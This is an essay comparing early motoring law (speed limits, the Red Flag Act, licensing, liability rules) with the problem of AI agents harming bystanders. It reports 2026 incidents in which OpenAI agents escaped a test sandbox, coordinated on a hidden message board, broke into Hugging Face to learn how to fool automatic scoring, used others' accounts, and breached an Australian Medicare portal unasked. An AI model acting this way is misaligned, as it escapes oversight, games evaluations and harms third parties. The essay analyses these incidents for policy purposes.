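# How early motoring law handled harms to bystanders, and what AI agents can learn from it

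## Cars, bystanders and AI agents: the two situations compared

Early motoring law is the body of statutes and court rulings through which governments, mostly in Europe and North America, responded to motor vehicles between the 1860s and the 1930s. Much of it dealt with cars injuring and killing bystanders. A bystander is someone harmed by a machine who does not use it, own it or have a contract with anyone who does. Legislators responded with speed limits, driving licences, rules of the road, number plates and compulsory insurance, while judges decided who had to pay.

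AI agents are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions themselves, such as running code, sending messages or buying things, without a person approving each step. Like early cars, they can harm bystanders. In June and July 2026, agents that OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, was running for its own purposes broke into the computers of an Australian government agency and a company called Hugging Face, neither of which had any part in the work. Motoring law is a natural place to look for remedies because it is a long, well-documented record of how societies coped with a dangerous private machine in a public space. But AI agents resemble cars more closely in some respects than in others.

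### The road, from 1896 to the 1920s

Around 1900 a car cost more than most working families earned in a year, and the United States had about 8,000 cars. The anthropologist Lochlann Jain, who studied American court decisions on car injuries, describes the early drivers in *Dangerous Instrumentality* (2004) as a wealthy elite with powerful industry lobbyists on their side. They drove on streets full of pedestrians, horses, handcarts and children at play.

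On 17 August 1896 a car giving demonstration rides in the grounds of the Crystal Palace, in south London, struck and killed Bridget Driscoll, who had come with her teenage daughter to see a dancing display. Histories usually name her as the first pedestrian in Britain killed by a petrol-driven car. The driver worked for the company showing the cars. Witnesses disagreed about his speed, the inquest jury returned a verdict of accidental death, and nobody was prosecuted.

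The first recorded American death came three years later, in September 1899, when Henry Bliss got off a streetcar in New York, turned to help another passenger down and stepped into the path of an electric taxi. Police arrested the driver, who faced a manslaughter charge and went free. Bliss had been a passenger on the streetcar, but he was a bystander to the taxi.

Motor vehicle deaths in the United States then rose very quickly, from about 4,200 in 1913 to between 20,000 and 22,000 in 1925, depending on the count. Britain began its official national count in 1926 and recorded 4,886 deaths that year. Jain writes that within 25 years of Bliss's death, cars had become the leading cause of accidental death in the United States. Jain adds that they were also the leading cause of all deaths under the age of 42, but this is hard to believe because tuberculosis killed several times as many Americans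 as cars did that decade.

About half of the people killed on British roads around 1930 were pedestrians. In the United States in the late 1920s, the share was closer to two in five because many drivers and passengers died on country roads, but pedestrians made up most of the deaths in big cities. Perhaps a quarter of the Americans killed on the roads in the mid-1920s were children under fifteen. According to Jain, cars had killed 1,000 children in New York City before the First World War.

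American motoring deaths per vehicle fell throughout this period, from roughly 33 for every 10,000 vehicles in 1913 to about 11 in 1925. That was little comfort to pedestrians, because there were about sixteen times as many vehicles by the end. A driver might reasonably care about the risk of a single trip, but a pedestrian was exposed to the combined risk of everyone else's trips.

Bystanders also lack several advantages that drivers and passengers have. A driver who fears the danger can slow down, buy a better car or stay at home, and a passenger can refuse the ride. Both get a journey in return for the risk. Both have usually dealt with a dealer or a cab company beforehand, so they can bargain over safety and have a contract to sue on if things go wrong. Driscoll and Bliss had none of these advantages. No manufacturer lost a sale because its cars were dangerous to the people they hit.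 Economists would call such injuries an externality, a harm that falls on someone outside the bargain between buyer and seller.

Jain also notes that drivers are bystanders for part of the day, if only when walking from the parked car to the shop. By 1925, when there were about 20 million vehicles on American roads, many households therefore had an interest both as drivers and as bystanders. In 1900 hardly any did, and with few exceptions the people who bore the risk were not the people who rode in the cars.

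### Agents on the internet

Behind an AI agent there is at least one company and often two. The developer trains the model or builds the agent, and corresponds to the car manufacturer. The operator is the person or company that sets the agent to work and can stop it, and corresponds most closely to the car's owner. If a travel agency pays an AI company for a model and has it book hotels, the AI company is the developer and the travel agency is the operator. In both of the 2026 incidents, OpenAI was the developer and the operator, which makes them simpler than many later incidents are likely to be.

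Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) warn that an agent's "principal", the person or company it acts for, may be impossible to find. Someone could start an agent and hide their connection to it, or an agent with no principal might keep itself running on poorly monitored machines.

More than half of internet traffic no longer comes from humans, and requests from AI agents have risen by over 1,700%, according to Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites. The first number is a poor measure of agents because it includes search-engine crawlers and other simple programs that have run on the web for decades. The growth rate is more informative, although growth that steep normally starts from a small base.

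Like a public road, the internet is shared infrastructure that many strangers use at once and nobody can easily avoid. An organisation with a website receives requests from whoever sends them. It can post instructions for automated visitors, but these work only if the agents follow them. It can also tighten its security, much as a pedestrian can look both ways, but it cannot publish anything online and stay out of reach of other people's agents. The individuals whose records sit on its servers have even less say, since they did not choose the server.

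### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype, on ExploitGym, a set of exercises that measures how well an AI system can attack software. For the test, OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse such work and left off the filters it applies to its public products. It meant to keep the agents in a closed environment, cut off from the internet and from one another, but they got out.

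The most detailed independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of these agents later took part in the attack. Some of the exercises were impossible because of an oversight by the people who wrote them, and the agents that tried to cheat had usually been assigned one of these.

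OpenAI and METR have given different accounts of why the agents attacked. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described models so fixed on solving ExploitGym that they went to Hugging Face to steal the solutions. METR concluded that the agents could already produce the required answers, and attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it. METR's account is better supported because it draws on about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' written reasoning. But OpenAI set the dates under investigation and could redact information that was not yet public, and there was so much material that the investigators had to use AI tools for much of the reading, though they say these tools are often unreliable.

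According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no sign of tampering with its public models. It rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and hired outside forensic specialists. It also advised users to change their own access tokens, which left some of the cleanup to people further removed from the incident. A week after admitting responsibility, OpenAI added that its agents had also used accounts belonging to others on four more services.

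OpenAI was a customer of Hugging Face, so the two were not strictly strangers. But that relationship had nothing to do with the test, and Hugging Face had no more say in the test than Driscoll had in the demonstration rides.

The attack on Hugging Face peaked from 11 to 13 July, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), which is also the source for the dates below. When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it had already reported it to law enforcement but did not know whose agents were responsible or which model they ran on. OpenAI did not know either, and on 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data had been affected. An internal monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July, OpenAI found evidence against its own agents on 20 July, and it disclosed this publicly the next day.

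An earlier incident is relevant to whether OpenAI should have known sooner. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that after an outage on 4 July, the company discovered that its agents had compromised an internal system. It cleared the agents' message board, repaired the flaw by 6 July and resumed training, but two days later the agents had built a new board by other means. In a passage Forlini quotes, OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

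The tracing depended on OpenAI keeping records, searching them and then owning up. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that on the day of the admission it was still unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint, although its chief executive said he believed there had been no malicious intent. That November, California sued OpenAI over the attack. If OpenAI had been less forthcoming, Hugging Face might still have only a police report. Hadfield and colleagues point out that people harmed by untraceable agents have no recourse, and they propose agent IDs that would link each agent to a responsible person or company.

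### The Medicare portal

The Australian case began earlier but came to light later. Services Australia, the government agency that runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, has a web portal that publishes statistics on matters such as spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened there from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament.

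In the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then gained access to the Medicare portal and retrieved public and non-public material. Nobody had asked it to attack anything. This is perhaps the more instructive of the two incidents, because an ordinary customer might give an agent the same kind of task.

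OpenAI had noted the breach internally by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of runs. It told Services Australia on 10 September, twelve weeks after the breach and about four weeks after OpenAI knew of it, by emailing an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Agency staff found the email in a daily sweep the following afternoon, almost 36 hours after it arrived. The news reached the prime minister's office and the country's cyber security coordinator on 19 September. The Australian government, not OpenAI, was responsible for that last delay.

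Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September. He complained that the company had taken "way too long" to tell the government, as SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports, and said investigators were still working out which other government systems the agent had affected. OpenAI apologised and set up an Australian task force within the week.

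Albanese said no personal information was believed to be involved in the incident, and OpenAI's own review found no evidence that the agent had read patient records, taken credentials or deleted anything. The damage consisted of exposed internal files, a forensic investigation and considerable alarm among officials. The incident also led to a government review, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, which covers reporting obligations and criminal offences as well as the incident itself.

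This harm is slight compared with a death on the road. But early cars also frightened horses and wrecked carts, and the law had to settle who paid for that damage too. Forlini raises the possibility of a similar attack on a bank or a hospital, where the harm could be as serious as a road death.

### Three rules about who pays

Criminal courts can punish a careless driver, but compensation for a funeral or lost wages comes through a civil claim, whose outcome depends on which rule of liability applies. Jain examines an American case, *Lewis v. Amorous*, that involves all three main rules. In September 1905 a car struck and killed Branch Lewis, a nine-year-old boy on his way to join friends who were skating on a road in Atlanta. The driver, Percy Pybus, was 19 and had no licence. He had borrowed the car from a friend, Clinton Amorous, whose father owned it. The boy's mother, Rosa Lewis, sued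 the father and the two owners of the garage that housed the car, and asked for $20,000.

Negligence, or fault, is a failure to take reasonable care, meaning the care a sensible person would have taken. The injured person must prove that the other side was negligent and that the negligence caused the injury. If the driver was careful, the bystander collects nothing, however bad the injury. Everyone in the Lewis case agreed that Pybus had been negligent. Mrs Lewis argued that the owner and the garage had been negligent too, because they had let an inexperienced youth take out a powerful and complicated machine.

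Vicarious liability is one person's duty to pay for harm done by another. The standard example is an employer, who must pay when an employee carelessly injures someone in the course of the job, even if the employer did nothing wrong. It requires a wrong by the person who did the harm and the right sort of relationship between the two people. Mrs Lewis tried to establish that relationship by arguing that Pybus, who had the car with Clinton's permission, was acting as the defendants' agent (in the old legal sense of a person who acts for someone else).

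Under strict liability, a person must pay for harm even after taking reasonable care. The claimant must still show that the thing in question caused the injury, but need not show that the defendant was careless. Courts had long applied such rules to dynamite and ferocious animals, and Mrs Lewis's lawyers argued that the car belonged in the same class, as a "dangerous instrumentality". Georgia's Court of Appeals rejected this argument in 1907, and other American courts cited the decision for years afterwards.

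The choice of rule would matter a great deal to Hugging Face. In a negligence claim, it would have to prove that OpenAI's precautions were inadequate. The episode of 4 July would help, but OpenAI holds most of the evidence. Under strict liability, Hugging Face would need to show only that OpenAI's agents did the damage, which OpenAI has admitted. Vicarious liability fits badly because it requires a wrong committed by a person, and an AI agent is not a person in law. Hadfield and colleagues describe proposals in Argentina and Delaware for companies that AI agents would run and that could sue and be sued. They doubt that accountability requires such companies, since existing law can already hold the people and corporations behind an agent responsible, and they worry that a corporation could use one to shed its own liability.

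### Five conditions that motoring law could take for granted

Statutes and court rulings about cars differed a good deal from country to country, but they all applied in a physical setting that no legislator had to create. Five features of that setting matter for the comparison with AI agents.

A car was large and loud, and it did its damage in plain view. A constable could time it over a measured distance, and a witness could describe it or read its plate.

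A car had one driver controlling it. People often disputed who should pay for the harm, as in Atlanta, where the car had passed from father to son to friend, but it was clear who was driving. A legislature could therefore direct its rules at a person who would understand them, and threaten that person with a fine. By contrast, about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and one of them was assigning work to others.

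When a car injured someone, people noticed at once. Even if the driver fled, there was an injured person, a known time and place, and usually a witness. The victim of the Medicare breach didn't notice it for twelve weeks and might never have noticed.

A car collision happened in one place, under that place's law, and the driver was normally still there when the police came. Cars did cross borders, and states and countries had to agree on whose plates and licences to honour, but each collision still fell under one jurisdiction. By contrast, Services Australia's portal was subject to Australian law, while the company whose AI agent broke into it was in California.

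Roads also had an authority in charge, usually a town, county or state, which could put up signs, station police officers, close a street to traffic or ban unregistered vehicles. No single body has that power over the internet, whose cables, servers and websites belong to thousands of owners. When the intruders attacked Hugging Face, the company had to spot them and shut them out itself.

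## Red flags, speed limits and bans

The British Parliament set limits on the weight and speed of road engines, and rules for how many people had to attend them, before it considered who should drive or who should pay for harm. Such rules work before anyone gets hurt, so bystanders can benefit without suing. But the rules have to be enforced, and they have to suit the machine.

### Walking pace, 1861 to 1896

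In the preamble to the *Locomotive Act 1861*, Parliament said that locomotives were "likely to become common" on the roads. These were steam engines, mostly traction engines that hauled loads and farm machinery. Their makers wanted a law to settle the engines' right to use the roads and the scale of tolls. Parliament set limits of 10 miles an hour in the country and 5 in towns, and required at least two people to run each engine. A driver who went faster risked a fine of up to £5, or £10 if he owned the engine.

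Four years later, the Locomotives Act 1865, usually known as the Red Flag Act, cut the limits to 4 miles an hour in the country and 2 in towns and raised the crew to three. One of them had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag, warn people riding or driving horses, signal the engine to stop when necessary and help horses past. The driver could not sound the whistle. An engine could weigh 14 tons and measure nine feet across. Most of these duties concerned horses because a horse that bolted from an engine could kill its rider or anyone in its path.

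In 1878 Parliament dropped the flag in England and let the person on foot walk 20 yards ahead instead of 60. Some counties kept the flag under local byelaws, and West Sussex wanted a second flag behind the engine. The speed limits and the requirement for a walker lasted until 1896, by which time they also applied to petrol cars. Popular accounts often wrongly say that the national flag rule lasted until then too, as does UK Parliament's *Look out in the blackout*.

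The UK's *Locomotives on Highways Act 1896* exempted light vehicles from the older Acts. To qualify, a vehicle had to weigh under three tons, give off no visible smoke or vapour in normal running and pull no more than one other vehicle. Parliament capped their speed at 14 miles an hour but let the Local Government Board, a government department, set a lower limit, and the Board chose 12.

The Act became law three days before Bridget Driscoll's death but did not take effect until November. Its speed limit applied to public highways, so it would probably not have covered demonstration rides in the Crystal Palace grounds anyway.

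Heavy engines stayed under the old rules. In 1916, *The Law of Locomotives*, published in the trade magazine *Commercial Motor*, still advised employers of the limits of 4 and 2 miles an hour.

### Twenty miles an hour and the speed trap

The UK Parliament's *Motor Car Act 1903* raised the limit to 20 miles an hour and let local authorities ask the Local Government Board for a limit of 10 in particular places. East Sussex applied for one in 1909, according to an official notice in The Gazette (1909). Stevenage's councillors voted unanimously to ask for 8, according to Stevenage Borough Council's *8 miles per hour*, although the section they cited provided only for a limit of 10.

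Parliament also created a separate offence of driving recklessly, negligently or at a speed dangerous to the public, given the state of the road and the traffic. A driver could therefore commit an offence at 15 miles an hour in a crowded street. Motorists resented that driving at 25 on an empty road was also illegal, even when it endangered nobody.

The penalty for speeding was £10 for a first offence, £20 for a second and up to £50 after that, according to Solicitors Journal's *Hold your horses*. A court could not suspend a licence for a first or second speeding offence, and it could not convict a driver on one witness's opinion of how fast the car was going.

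The police enforced that rule with speed traps. Constables hid beside a measured stretch of road, often a furlong (an eighth of a mile), and timed cars over it with a stopwatch. A car at exactly 20 miles an hour covers a furlong in 22.5 seconds, so a one-second timing error changes the result by nearly a mile an hour, and drivers could dispute the timing in court.

In 1905 a group of motorists founded the Automobile Association (AA), which sent out scouts on bicycles to warn drivers of police speed traps. *Motor-cars and the Rule in Rylands v. Fletcher* (Spencer, 1983) remarks that the AA came into being to frustrate British justice over speed limits. In *Betts v Stevens* (1909), the High Court held that a scout who warned speeding drivers of a trap was obstructing the police. The AA then told members that scouts would normally salute them, and to stop and ask why if one did not. Lord Alverstone,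 the chief justice who gave judgment against the scout, belonged to the AA by 1911.

Parliament passed the 1903 Act as a three-year measure, then renewed it repeatedly until 1930. By 1929 a Royal Commission, an official inquiry into transport, wanted it repealed. Deak, in *Compulsory Liability Insurance Under the British Road Traffic Acts*, quotes the commissioners' view that the law was obsolete and drivers generally disregarded many of its provisions.

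The *Road Traffic Act 1930*, which also made insurance compulsory, removed the speed limit for ordinary cars from the start of 1931. Parliament raised the maximum penalty for dangerous driving to £50 or four months in prison for a first conviction before magistrates, and added a lesser offence of careless driving. Buses could do 30 miles an hour, while lorries' limits depended on their weight and tyres. Heavy locomotives, the successors to the engines regulated in 1865, could do 5 miles an hour in the country and 3 in towns.

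### Thirty in towns, and the death figures

In April 1934, four years after Parliament abolished the old speed limit, the transport minister, Oliver Stanley, proposed a limit of 30 miles an hour in built-up areas. His speech appears in *Road Traffic Bill* in Hansard, the official record of Parliament's debates. Stanley still thought the old limit had failed because reasonable people saw no point in it. The new one would apply only where there were houses, crossings and children, and drivers could recognise such places by their street lighting.

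Stanley's argument for a speed limit applied even when the driver was not at fault. Three-quarters of the pedestrians killed on the roads died in built-up areas, and about half were children or old people. A child who ran into the road had a chance against a car doing 20 or 30 miles an hour and almost none against one doing 50. An inquest would probably blame the child. "But does it really matter very much whose fault it was?" Stanley asked. This is the best argument for restricting the machine, because a speed limit protects even bystanders who make mistakes.

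An MP pointed out in Hansard (1934) that the Royal Commission had advised against a speed limit in built-up areas, and Stanley admitted that he had not consulted the local authorities' associations. The bill became law on 31 July 1934. Commercial Motor's *The Road Traffic Act, 1934, Now Law* (1934) warned that councils would need months to survey their roads and put up signs. The limit took effect on 18 March 1935, so nearly all of the deaths in the first months of 1935 happened before it applied.

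| Year | Deaths on British roads | Limit for ordinary cars |
|---|---|---|
| 1929 | 6,696 | 20 mph |
| 1930 | 7,305 | 20 mph |
| 1931 | 6,690 | none |
| 1932 | 6,667 | none |
| 1933 | 7,202 | none |
| 1934 | 7,343 | none |
| 1935 | 6,502 | 30 mph in built-up areas from March |
| 1936 | 6,561 | 30 mph in built-up areas |

The 1931 figure is from the home secretary, in Hansard's *Street Accidents*, and the 1932 and 1933 figures are from the official return in Papers Past's *Road Accidents* (1934). Early counts often rose later. The first total for 1934, for example, was 7,272, in Taranaki Daily News' *Accidents Increase* (1935).

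Deaths fell by 8% in the first year without a speed limit, but abolishing the 20 mph limit may have changed actual speeds very little, because few drivers had obeyed it. Stanley attributed the fall partly to publicity and partly to a drop in the number of vehicles, and by early 1934 accidents were back to about the 1930 level. The later rise is also hard to attribute to faster cars, since deaths between 1932 and 1934 rose by nearly 50% among cyclists but by only about 4% among pedestrians, according to figures from the next minister, Leslie Hore-Belisha (Hansard, 1935).

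The fall in deaths of about 11% in 1935 looks more like the effect of a speed limit, since it came when drivers first had to slow down in towns. A newspaper report in Papers Past (1936) called it the first reduction since the invention of the motor car, overlooking the fall of 1931. But the government introduced pedestrian crossings at the same time as the speed limit, and a minister told the Lords, in Hansard (1934), to read the two clauses together. New drivers also had to pass a test from June 1935. National totals cannot separate these effects. The Department for Transport's *Facts on Road Fatalities* (2015) notes that official traffic records begin only in 1949, so nobody can calculate deaths per mile driven for these years. Deaths did stay near 6,600 a year until 1938 while the number of vehicles kept growing.

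### American bans and the Cincinnati governor

Some American towns banned cars altogether. The village council on Mackinac Island in Michigan did so in 1898 after complaints about frightened horses, and the ban still stands. Nantucket, an island off Massachusetts, kept cars out until 1918, and Bar Harbor, a summer resort in Maine, until 1913. These places had few roads leading in, and their visitors could manage without a car.

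In big cities the hostility was sometimes violent. Mobs attacked cars in New York at least thirteen times in 1904, and police had to protect motorists along several streets (Pearl, 2020, *Hands Off the Wheel*). New York did not ban cars, and by 1912 the city had more motor vehicles than horse-drawn carriages.

Cincinnati came closest to building a speed limit into cars. In 1923 more than 42,000 people, about one resident in ten, signed a petition to require a governor on every car in the city, a mechanical device that would cut the engine at 25 miles an hour. Car dealers and motoring clubs campaigned hard against the measure, and voters rejected it heavily that November. The historian Peter Norton, who tells the story in *Fighting Traffic* (2008), treats the fight as the moment when the industry saw how much it had to lose from city rules and began to organise nationally.

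A speed governor would have made speed traps unnecessary, because cars could not have exceeded 25 mph. It would also have limited them to that speed on empty roads outside the city, where there were no pedestrians to protect.

### Did the red flag strangle the British car industry?

According to the popular story, Britain led the world in steam engines, but Parliament's Red Flag Act required a man with a flag to walk in front of them, so the French and Germans built the cars. Opponents of new technology rules have used this story for years. In 2018 South Korea's president, Moon Jae-in, cited the act when arguing for looser rules on internet banks. In debates about AI, people use it to warn that lawmakers who regulate early, out of fear, will hand the industry to another country.

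There is some truth in the claim that the 1865 Act held back British motoring. Soon after it passed, a writer in Charles Dickens's magazine (reproduced by Dickens Journals Online) said that steam omnibuses were now "out of the question" and wondered whether Parliament had been a little too restrictive. Carl Benz patented a petrol car in Germany in 1886, but for the next ten years anyone driving one lawfully on an English road needed a companion on foot and had to keep to 4 miles an hour. The early British makers campaigned for the 1896 Act, and the best known of them, Daimler in Coventry, started with German patents.

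However, the dates weaken the story that the Acts held back British motoring. Britain's steam carriages flourished in the 1830s but had almost vanished by 1860, before either Act. T. R. Nicholson's *The Birth of the British Motor Car* (1982) describes the road engines of that time as overwhelmingly agricultural. There was also little car industry to lose in the 1880s, since Benz sold only about 25 cars in the first seven years. Britain lost perhaps five years in the early 1890s, when French firms began building cars in some numbers.

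That could still have mattered, but the industry's later record suggests other things mattered more. Britain made about 34,000 vehicles in 1913, compared with about 45,000 in France and 485,000 in the United States. The economic historian S. B. Saul, in *The Motor Industry in Britain to 1914* (1962), blamed British makers for building too many models in small numbers and preferring fine engineering to cheap production. American firms also developed under speed limits. Connecticut passed the first state motor vehicle law in 1901, and by 1907 state laws differed so much that the industry was lobbying Congress for a single federal one. Yet by 1908 the country had 255 car manufacturers, according to Pearl. He concludes that cost, convenience and taste usually shape such transitions more than law does.

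Requiring someone to walk ahead with a red flag was a reasonable precaution for a 14-ton engine among horses. Parliament's mistake was to let the same rule cover light cars for a decade after they appeared. This is a stronger argument for writing AI rules narrowly and revising them often than for having no rules. An expiry date alone would not solve the problem, since the Act of 1903 was meant to last three years and lasted much longer.

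### What speed means for an agent

A car's speed matters to a pedestrian because the energy of an impact rises with the square of the speed, so a car doing 40 hits with four times the energy of one doing 20. An agent's speed is the number of actions it takes in a given time multiplied by the number of copies running, and it involves no such impact.

Stanley's other point, that speed "reduces our power to deal with the unexpected", does carry over to AI agents. If an agent is damaging somebody's system, the total harm is roughly the number of actions per hour, times the harm each one does, times the hours until somebody stops it. Slowing the agent reduces the number of actions per hour and gives people more time to notice.

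The two incidents of 2026 show where a cap on speed helps. The attack on Hugging Face had passed its peak six days before OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert, and a slower attack would have left more time to respond. In the Medicare case, where a single agent was at work, a cap would probably have made no difference. A cap also has a drawback for agents that it does not have for cars, because slow intruders on a network are harder to spot. Human hackers often go slowly for that reason.

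The internet's usual equivalent of a speed limit is the rate limit, a cap on how many requests one user or program may make in a given period. The host, meaning whoever runs the website or service, normally sets it. When a visitor exceeds the cap, the server refuses the extra requests and returns a standard error message. This makes a rate limit easier to enforce than an early road speed limit, which relied on constables with stopwatches.

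But the host has to know who is making the requests. If a site allows 60 requests a minute for each account, 700 agents with an account each can make 42,000 a minute without breaking the rule. Agents can also use other people's accounts, as OpenAI's did. And one host's limit does not protect a small charity or clinic that has never set its own.

A limit built into the agent, like Cincinnati's governor, would apply wherever the agent went and would protect hosts that had done nothing to protect themselves. The developer could cap how fast the model works for any one customer, and the operator could cap how many copies run at once. Most AI companies already limit customers' use of their models, mainly to share out computing capacity. Unlike a governor in 1923, software could apply a strict cap on strangers' systems and a looser one on the operator's own. Cars are beginning to gain a similar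 ability to respond to where they are. Since July 2024, new cars in the European Union have had to carry a system that detects the local speed limit and alerts the driver, who can override it.

Built-in limits leave bystanders dependent on the company that runs the agent, which gains from speed and bears little of the risk. Bystanders also depend on the agent staying within those limits. A car's governor could fail or its owner could tamper with it, but the car could not try to get around it, whereas OpenAI's agents have looked for ways around their limits more than once. Built-in limits therefore need a backstop outside the agent's reach, such as the host's own controls.

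Hosts can also refuse agents entirely, as Mackinac Island refused cars. Since 2025, Cloudflare has offered new customers a default setting that blocks crawlers collecting text for AI companies. As on Mackinac, a ban is practical mainly for hosts that can do without the visitors it excludes. A shop that wants customers' agents to place orders cannot block all agents.

One clause of the 1930 Act might transfer to AI agents better than the speed limits. If an employer issued a timetable that a driver could keep only by speeding, the prosecution could use the timetable as evidence that the employer had incited the offence. The employer could rebut this evidence, but had to offer an explanation. A similar rule for operators would let a court treat an impossible task, like some of the exercises in OpenAI's test, as evidence against whoever set it, without asking what the agent "intended".

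### Restricted, withheld and withdrawn models

Developers also limit who can use a model. In November 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms, as it explained in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable has strong safeguards and is open to the public. Mythos is available by application to organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research. Parliament similarly gave each class of vehicle its own speed limit in 1930, although with AI models the company decides the classes.

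A developer can also hold a model back without being ordered to. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its makers intend.

The US government has gone further. In June 2026 a presidential order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government early access to their strongest models. But on 12 June the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, using export controls, which normally govern what American firms may supply to foreigners. The models became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October 2026 an article in the legal publication Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions*, described the result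 as a licensing system in practice.

In 1903, no government could have taken every car of one make off the road within days. A company that runs its models on its own computers can switch them off for everyone, so the power to order a shutdown is far stronger than any power Parliament had over cars. But the law behind it is less open. Drivers in 1903 knew the speed limit was 20 mph, and MPs had debated it. The Information reported that, as of early November 2026, the administration was refusing to release information on its testing framework, so outsiders can hardly judge which risks the government had in mind or whether they included harm to bystanders.

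Withdrawal also fails for open-weight models, whose developers publish the files needed to run them. Anyone can keep a copy, and the developer cannot recall it.

A ban on release also doesn't cover a company's internal use of its models. Both of the 2026 attacks came from agents that OpenAI was running for itself, and the Medicare breach happened while Anthropic's two models were off the market.

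## Licensing the driver

A speed limit applies to every driver, but the state can refuse or withdraw an individual's driving licence. Licensing can protect bystanders by keeping unfit people off the road, requiring people to learn to drive, and letting the state take licences away from drivers who behave badly. The first licensing systems did little to screen drivers and almost nothing to teach them.

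### Permission without a test

Carl Benz forgot to steer at the first public demonstration of his car and hit a wall. After several more accidents, and complaints about the noise and smell, the mayor of Mannheim banned the car from the city's main roads, as McLachlan (2022) recounts in *How might Driver Licensing and Vehicle Registration evolve*. Benz asked the Grand Duchy of Baden for a permit and in 1888 received one that allowed the car on the roads but certified nothing about the driver.

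From August 1893 the Paris police required drivers to pass a test and carry a certificate of competence, which may have been the first such rule anywhere. Britain did not require a test for another four decades. Under the Motor Car Act 1903, a county or borough council had to give a year's licence to any resident who was old enough, paid five shillings and was not disqualified, even one who had never driven.

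McLachlan sees the early licence mainly as a tax and a list of drivers. In Victoria, Australia, the Motor Car Act of 1930 created or expanded 21 fees and ten penalties but added nothing on driver training.

Many places licensed paid drivers before owners. Ontario licensed chauffeurs from 1909 and private motorists from 1927. A federal table, *Year of First State Driver License Law and First Driver Examination* (1997), gives the American dates. New York State licensed chauffeurs in 1910 and everyone else in 1924, although New York City had covered all its drivers by 1917. Massachusetts examined chauffeurs from 1907 and other drivers from 1920. Pedestrians were in at least as much danger from an owner at the wheel as from a chauffeur, so the chauffeur laws probably did more for passengers, and for employers who trusted a stranger with an expensive car, than for bystanders.

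### The driving test arrives

Parliament introduced the British driving test in the Road Traffic Act 1934. Tests were voluntary from March 1935 and compulsory from 1 June for anyone who had started driving on or after 1 April 1934. Drivers who had started earlier never had to take the test. There were no test centres, so examiners met candidates at railway stations and in parks. About 63% passed.

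American states added tests one by one over half a century. Massachusetts and Missouri passed the first state licence laws in 1903, and Rhode Island was the first to examine all new drivers, in 1908. Missouri did not require a test until 1952. Georgia, where Percy Pybus killed Branch Lewis in 1905, had no state licence law until 1937 and no test until 1939. According to the Federal Highway Administration's *Driver Licensing*, every state has required a licence since 1954 and an examination since 1959.

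| By the end of | States licensing drivers | States testing them |
|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 10 | 2 |
| 1925 | 16 | 9 |
| 1930 | 22 | 13 |
| 1940 | 44 | 33 |

These counts come from the federal table and cover the 48 contiguous states. They exclude laws that applied only to chauffeurs or to one city or county. In 1925 most states still let anyone drive.

### What licences did for road deaths

There is little evidence that early licences saved lives. The British test can have contributed little to the fall in road deaths in 1935, since it applied only to new drivers and only from June. American states introduced tests at different times, so those that tested early could be compared with those that tested late. There seems to be no careful study of this for the early decades, and it would be hard to do well, because most of the states that tested early were crowded and north-eastern and differed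 from the rest in other ways.

Modern studies measure the effects of changing licensing rules, not of requiring licences in the first place. The clearest results concern graduated licensing, which New Zealand introduced in 1987 and American states later copied. New drivers first drive under supervision, then alone with restrictions, such as no late-night driving, and finally without restrictions. *Graduated licensing laws and fatal crashes of teenage drivers* (2010) uses ratings of each American state's law as good, fair, marginal or poor, and relates them to quarterly counts of teenage drivers in fatal crashes from 1996 to 2007. Fatal crash rates among 15- to 17-year-olds were 30% lower under good laws than under poor ones, and 11% lower under fair laws.

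Part of that gain comes from keeping teenagers off the road at dangerous times, which any curfew would do. The programmes may also delay some crashes rather than prevent them. Masten, Foss and Marshall (2011, *JAMA*) found that the stronger programmes were associated with 26% fewer fatal crashes among 16-year-old drivers but 12% more among 18-year-olds.

The evidence for tests themselves is much weaker. The AAA Foundation's *Driver License Renewal Policies and Fatal Crash Involvement Rates of Older Drivers* used 27 years of data from 46 states but could not determine whether a road test at renewal saves lives. Only three states required all drivers above a certain age to take one, and two of them had done so for nearly the whole period, so there was almost no before-and-after data to compare. Hamann et al. (2025) still describe the data on whether renewal rules prevent crashes as limited.

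Screening also disappoints for a statistical reason. An Australian parliamentary committee concluded in 1982, in a passage McLachlan quotes, that no test could exclude the drivers most likely to crash without also excluding very many who never would. Suppose one candidate in a hundred will cause a serious crash, and a test fails 80% of those and 20% of everyone else. Out of 10,000 candidates, it fails 80 dangerous drivers and 1,980 harmless ones. No government would accept about 25 wrong refusals for each right one, so governments set the pass mark low and the test excludes only the plainly incompetent.

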